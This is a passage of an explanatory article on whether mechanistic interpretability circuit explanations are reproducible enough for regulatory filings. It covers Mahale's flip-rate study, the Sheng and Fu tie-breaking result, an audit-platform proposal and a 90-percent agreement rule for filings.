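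Mahale took options for seven such choices from published software, which gave 18,480 combinations, and publicly recorded the plan before the main run. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement like one a provider might file. In the main version, the statement said whether the circuit was mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether its size was sparse, moderate or distributed.

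The flip rate is the probability that two different combinations of settings, picked at random, lead to different statements. Suppose that three analysts study the same model. Ana and Ben place the behaviour in early layers, and Carla places it in late layers. Of the three possible pairs, Ana and Ben agree, while Ana and Carla disagree, and so do Ben and Carla. The flip rate is therefore 2/3. In general, if N analyses produce n₁ copies of one statement, n₂ of another and so on, then

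flip rate = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)].

For the three analysts this gives 1 − (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (3 × 2) = 2/3, as before.

### How often the statements differed

| Circuits compared | Content of the statement | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | Layers and size | 73.2% |
| All, with the same measure of effect | Layers and size | 59.4% |
| All | Layers only | 57.3% |
| Same size | Layers only | 27.1% |
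| Random connections, same size | Layers only | 38.2% |

Mahale set the threshold for instability at 20 percent in advance, and every figure in the table exceeds it. Fixing the measure of effect reduced the flip rate more than fixing any other single choice, but most pairs still differed. The study also tried simpler statements, meant for people affected by a decision, that named the part of the input that mattered. Even when only two such statements were possible, 39.5 percent of pairs differed.

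In the most common statement (41.1 percent of the total), the behaviour was in early layers and the circuit was distributed. In the next most common (28.5 percent), the behaviour was in late layers and the circuit was sparse. Mahale says these two statements contradict each other. If all the statements were mutually exclusive, at most 41.1 percent of the settings could have led to a true one.

But both statements may be true, because they mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000, nearly a third of all those in the network. The ten connections that matter most could be in late layers while most of the top 10,000 are in early ones. A regulator who read "early layers" in one filing and "late layers" in another would think they contradicted each other, but might not if the filings also gave the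 circuits' sizes.

Circuit size also affects Mahale's finding that the median pair of circuits had an overlap of only 4 percent. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. If a circuit of 10,000 connections contained every connection of a ten-connection circuit, their overlap would be only 0.1 percent.

The fairest comparison is therefore between circuits of the same size. Their statements differed less often than those for random connections, so the methods do find something about the model. All the disagreement in the 27.1 percent average came from circuits with fewer than 5,000 connections, because the rest all gave the same statement. Mahale's figures for each size, which come from statements that also mention size, imply that about 45 percent of same-size pairs differed among these smaller circuits. This figure matters more to a regulator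 than the average because people can read small circuits most easily.

Mahale warns that the results cover one small model and one task, and plans to repeat the study on a second small model, Pythia-160m. One of the scoring methods crashed, and 52.3 percent of the remaining 15,840 combinations yielded no circuit. Measuring how much performance fell without the circuit nearly always yielded one, but measuring how well the circuit worked alone yielded none 78 percent of the time. The first measure therefore accounts for about half of the circuits found.

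Mahale also chose how to turn circuits into statements. The boundaries between the size classes hardly matter, since other boundaries gave flip rates between 70 and 77 percent. But a different kind of statement could give a different result.

No analysts took part. The flip rate weights every combination of settings equally, but real analysts often use the same defaults, so they would probably agree more often. Some of the settings also answer different questions. One analyst may look for connections the model needs for a task, and another for connections that can do the task alone, so their statements could differ even if both are right.

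### Different circuits, same computation?

A more basic objection is that two different circuits may carry out the same computation. Mahale cites a proof-of-principle result by Méloux and colleagues that more than one explanation of a behaviour can meet the field's own criteria. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs for a fixed task and found circuits with different connections that did the same thing. If circuit-finding software picks one of many equivalent circuits, the flip rate reflects which one it happened to pick, and the analysts' filings could differ while both being correct.

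Mahale replies that the circuits were not interchangeable. Any two of them were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of the sentences, which is about what chance would produce given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement, was 0.015. Knowing which sentences one circuit completed correctly was therefore almost no help in predicting which ones another would.

This is a good answer to the claim that the circuits behave identically, but it doesn't show that their mechanisms differ. The smallest circuits were right on about 51 percent of examples. If being right means preferring the correct name to the other one in the sentence, that is hardly better than guessing, and two people who guess will also agree only by chance. A ten-connection circuit may include some connections the model needs for the task without being able to do the task itself. The largest circuits were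 right on about 95 percent of examples and agreed on 92 percent, so their low kappa reflects a small number of errors on different sentences. But those circuits all led to the same statement. The reply is therefore weakest for the small circuits, where most of the disagreement occurs, because many of them barely perform the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

### When two circuits count as the same

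Analysts can also disagree because they compare circuits in different ways. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained networks to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They tested whether an ordinary version of the network used the same circuit as a version in which training had kept 75 percent of the numerical settings at zero. For each version, they listed the ten highest-scoring attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. The overlap between the lists was 0.67, about what two lists sharing eight heads would have.

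However, many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so it tended to pick the same heads in both versions. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons. An analyst who didn't know about the ties could have reported in good faith that the two versions shared a circuit.

That experiment compared two versions of a network, but Sheng and Fu also extracted circuits repeatedly from the same version, which is closer to having two analysts study one system. The most important groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80 between extractions. For the version with most settings at zero, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77, so a high overlap is weak evidence unless the analyst also reports the overlap expected by chance.

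Some broader conclusions were more consistent. Sheng and Fu ranked three ways of preparing a network for its final training by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented the attention heads differently. Two analysts might therefore agree on which network has the larger circuit but name different components. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report what kind of circuit they extracted, their thresholds, how they broke ties, what they compared and how random selections scored.

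### Proposals for an audit

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly correct, but that their methods were too different for a direct comparison. Someone deciding whether to use the system could not have learned this from either of the first two papers.

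Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would keep reviewing findings after publication, and post failed replications and small corrections that rarely become papers. Auditors would also trace each claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. The proposal includes a preliminary checklist:

- **New data:** test the explanation on unfamiliar inputs and on deliberately changed ones.
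- **Selection:** use random or complete samples instead of favourable examples, and report failures.
- **Baselines:** repeat the analysis on a random network.
- **Causes:** intervene on the network instead of relying on correlations.

For experiments that copy activity between prompts, auditors would also check whether the result holds for different prompts. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and say that nobody should adopt an audit system before testing it in practice. Their checks are also quite general, so an auditor who follows them would know to ask for a random baseline, but not how far above it a circuit has to score.

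Mahale proposes a numerical rule instead. The company lists every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publishes the code that turns circuits into statements. It then runs all the combinations and calculates the share that produce the most common statement. With a tolerance of 10 percent, it may file that statement only if the share is at least 90 percent. None of the study's own statements passed, even at a tolerance of 20 percent. A practical advantage is that regulators don't have to decide which setting is correct.

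But someone still has to choose the settings on the list, and a company has an incentive to leave out those that give inconvenient results. It could also add many variants of its preferred analysis. If nine of ten combinations are nearly identical and produce the same statement, that statement passes at 90 percent, even if the tenth contradicts it. An independent body would therefore need to set the list, or at least be able to add to it. The rule also counts only combinations that yield a circuit, so the company should have to report how many yield none, as Mahale recommends.

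### What agreement would establish

If two analysts choose different settings and still give a regulator the same explanation, the explanation doesn't depend on the settings that differed, which rules out one source of error. If they used the same software with the same settings, their agreement shows only that the software gives repeatable results.

Mahale's random circuits show that agreement can be weak evidence for an explanation. Once a random selection reached 1,000 connections, it touched every component that the study tracked. Every such selection led to the same statement, giving a flip rate of zero, although the connections had nothing to do with the task. Analysts will also agree on a vague statement, such as that a behaviour "involves several layers". A regulator should therefore check whether analysts could have reached a different statement for another model or for random connections.

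Analysts can also share a mistake. If both use a probe to show that a layer predicts refusals, their agreement doesn't show that the layer causes them. Or they may both answer the wrong question, for example by describing the model's layers when the regulator wants to know about discrimination.

Disagreement is informative too, but one or both analysts may still be right. They may have measured different things, as in the two papers that Lan and colleagues describe. To find out, the analysts can exchange settings and try to reproduce each other's results. If both succeed, they can look for the choice that accounts for the difference.

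The loan applicant's question may be easier to settle than a question about circuits. Two analysts could agree on a change to her application, such as halving her debts, and run the bank's system on both versions. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, they will get the same result. They could still disagree about which changes to try, and about whether her income should stay fixed when her debts change.
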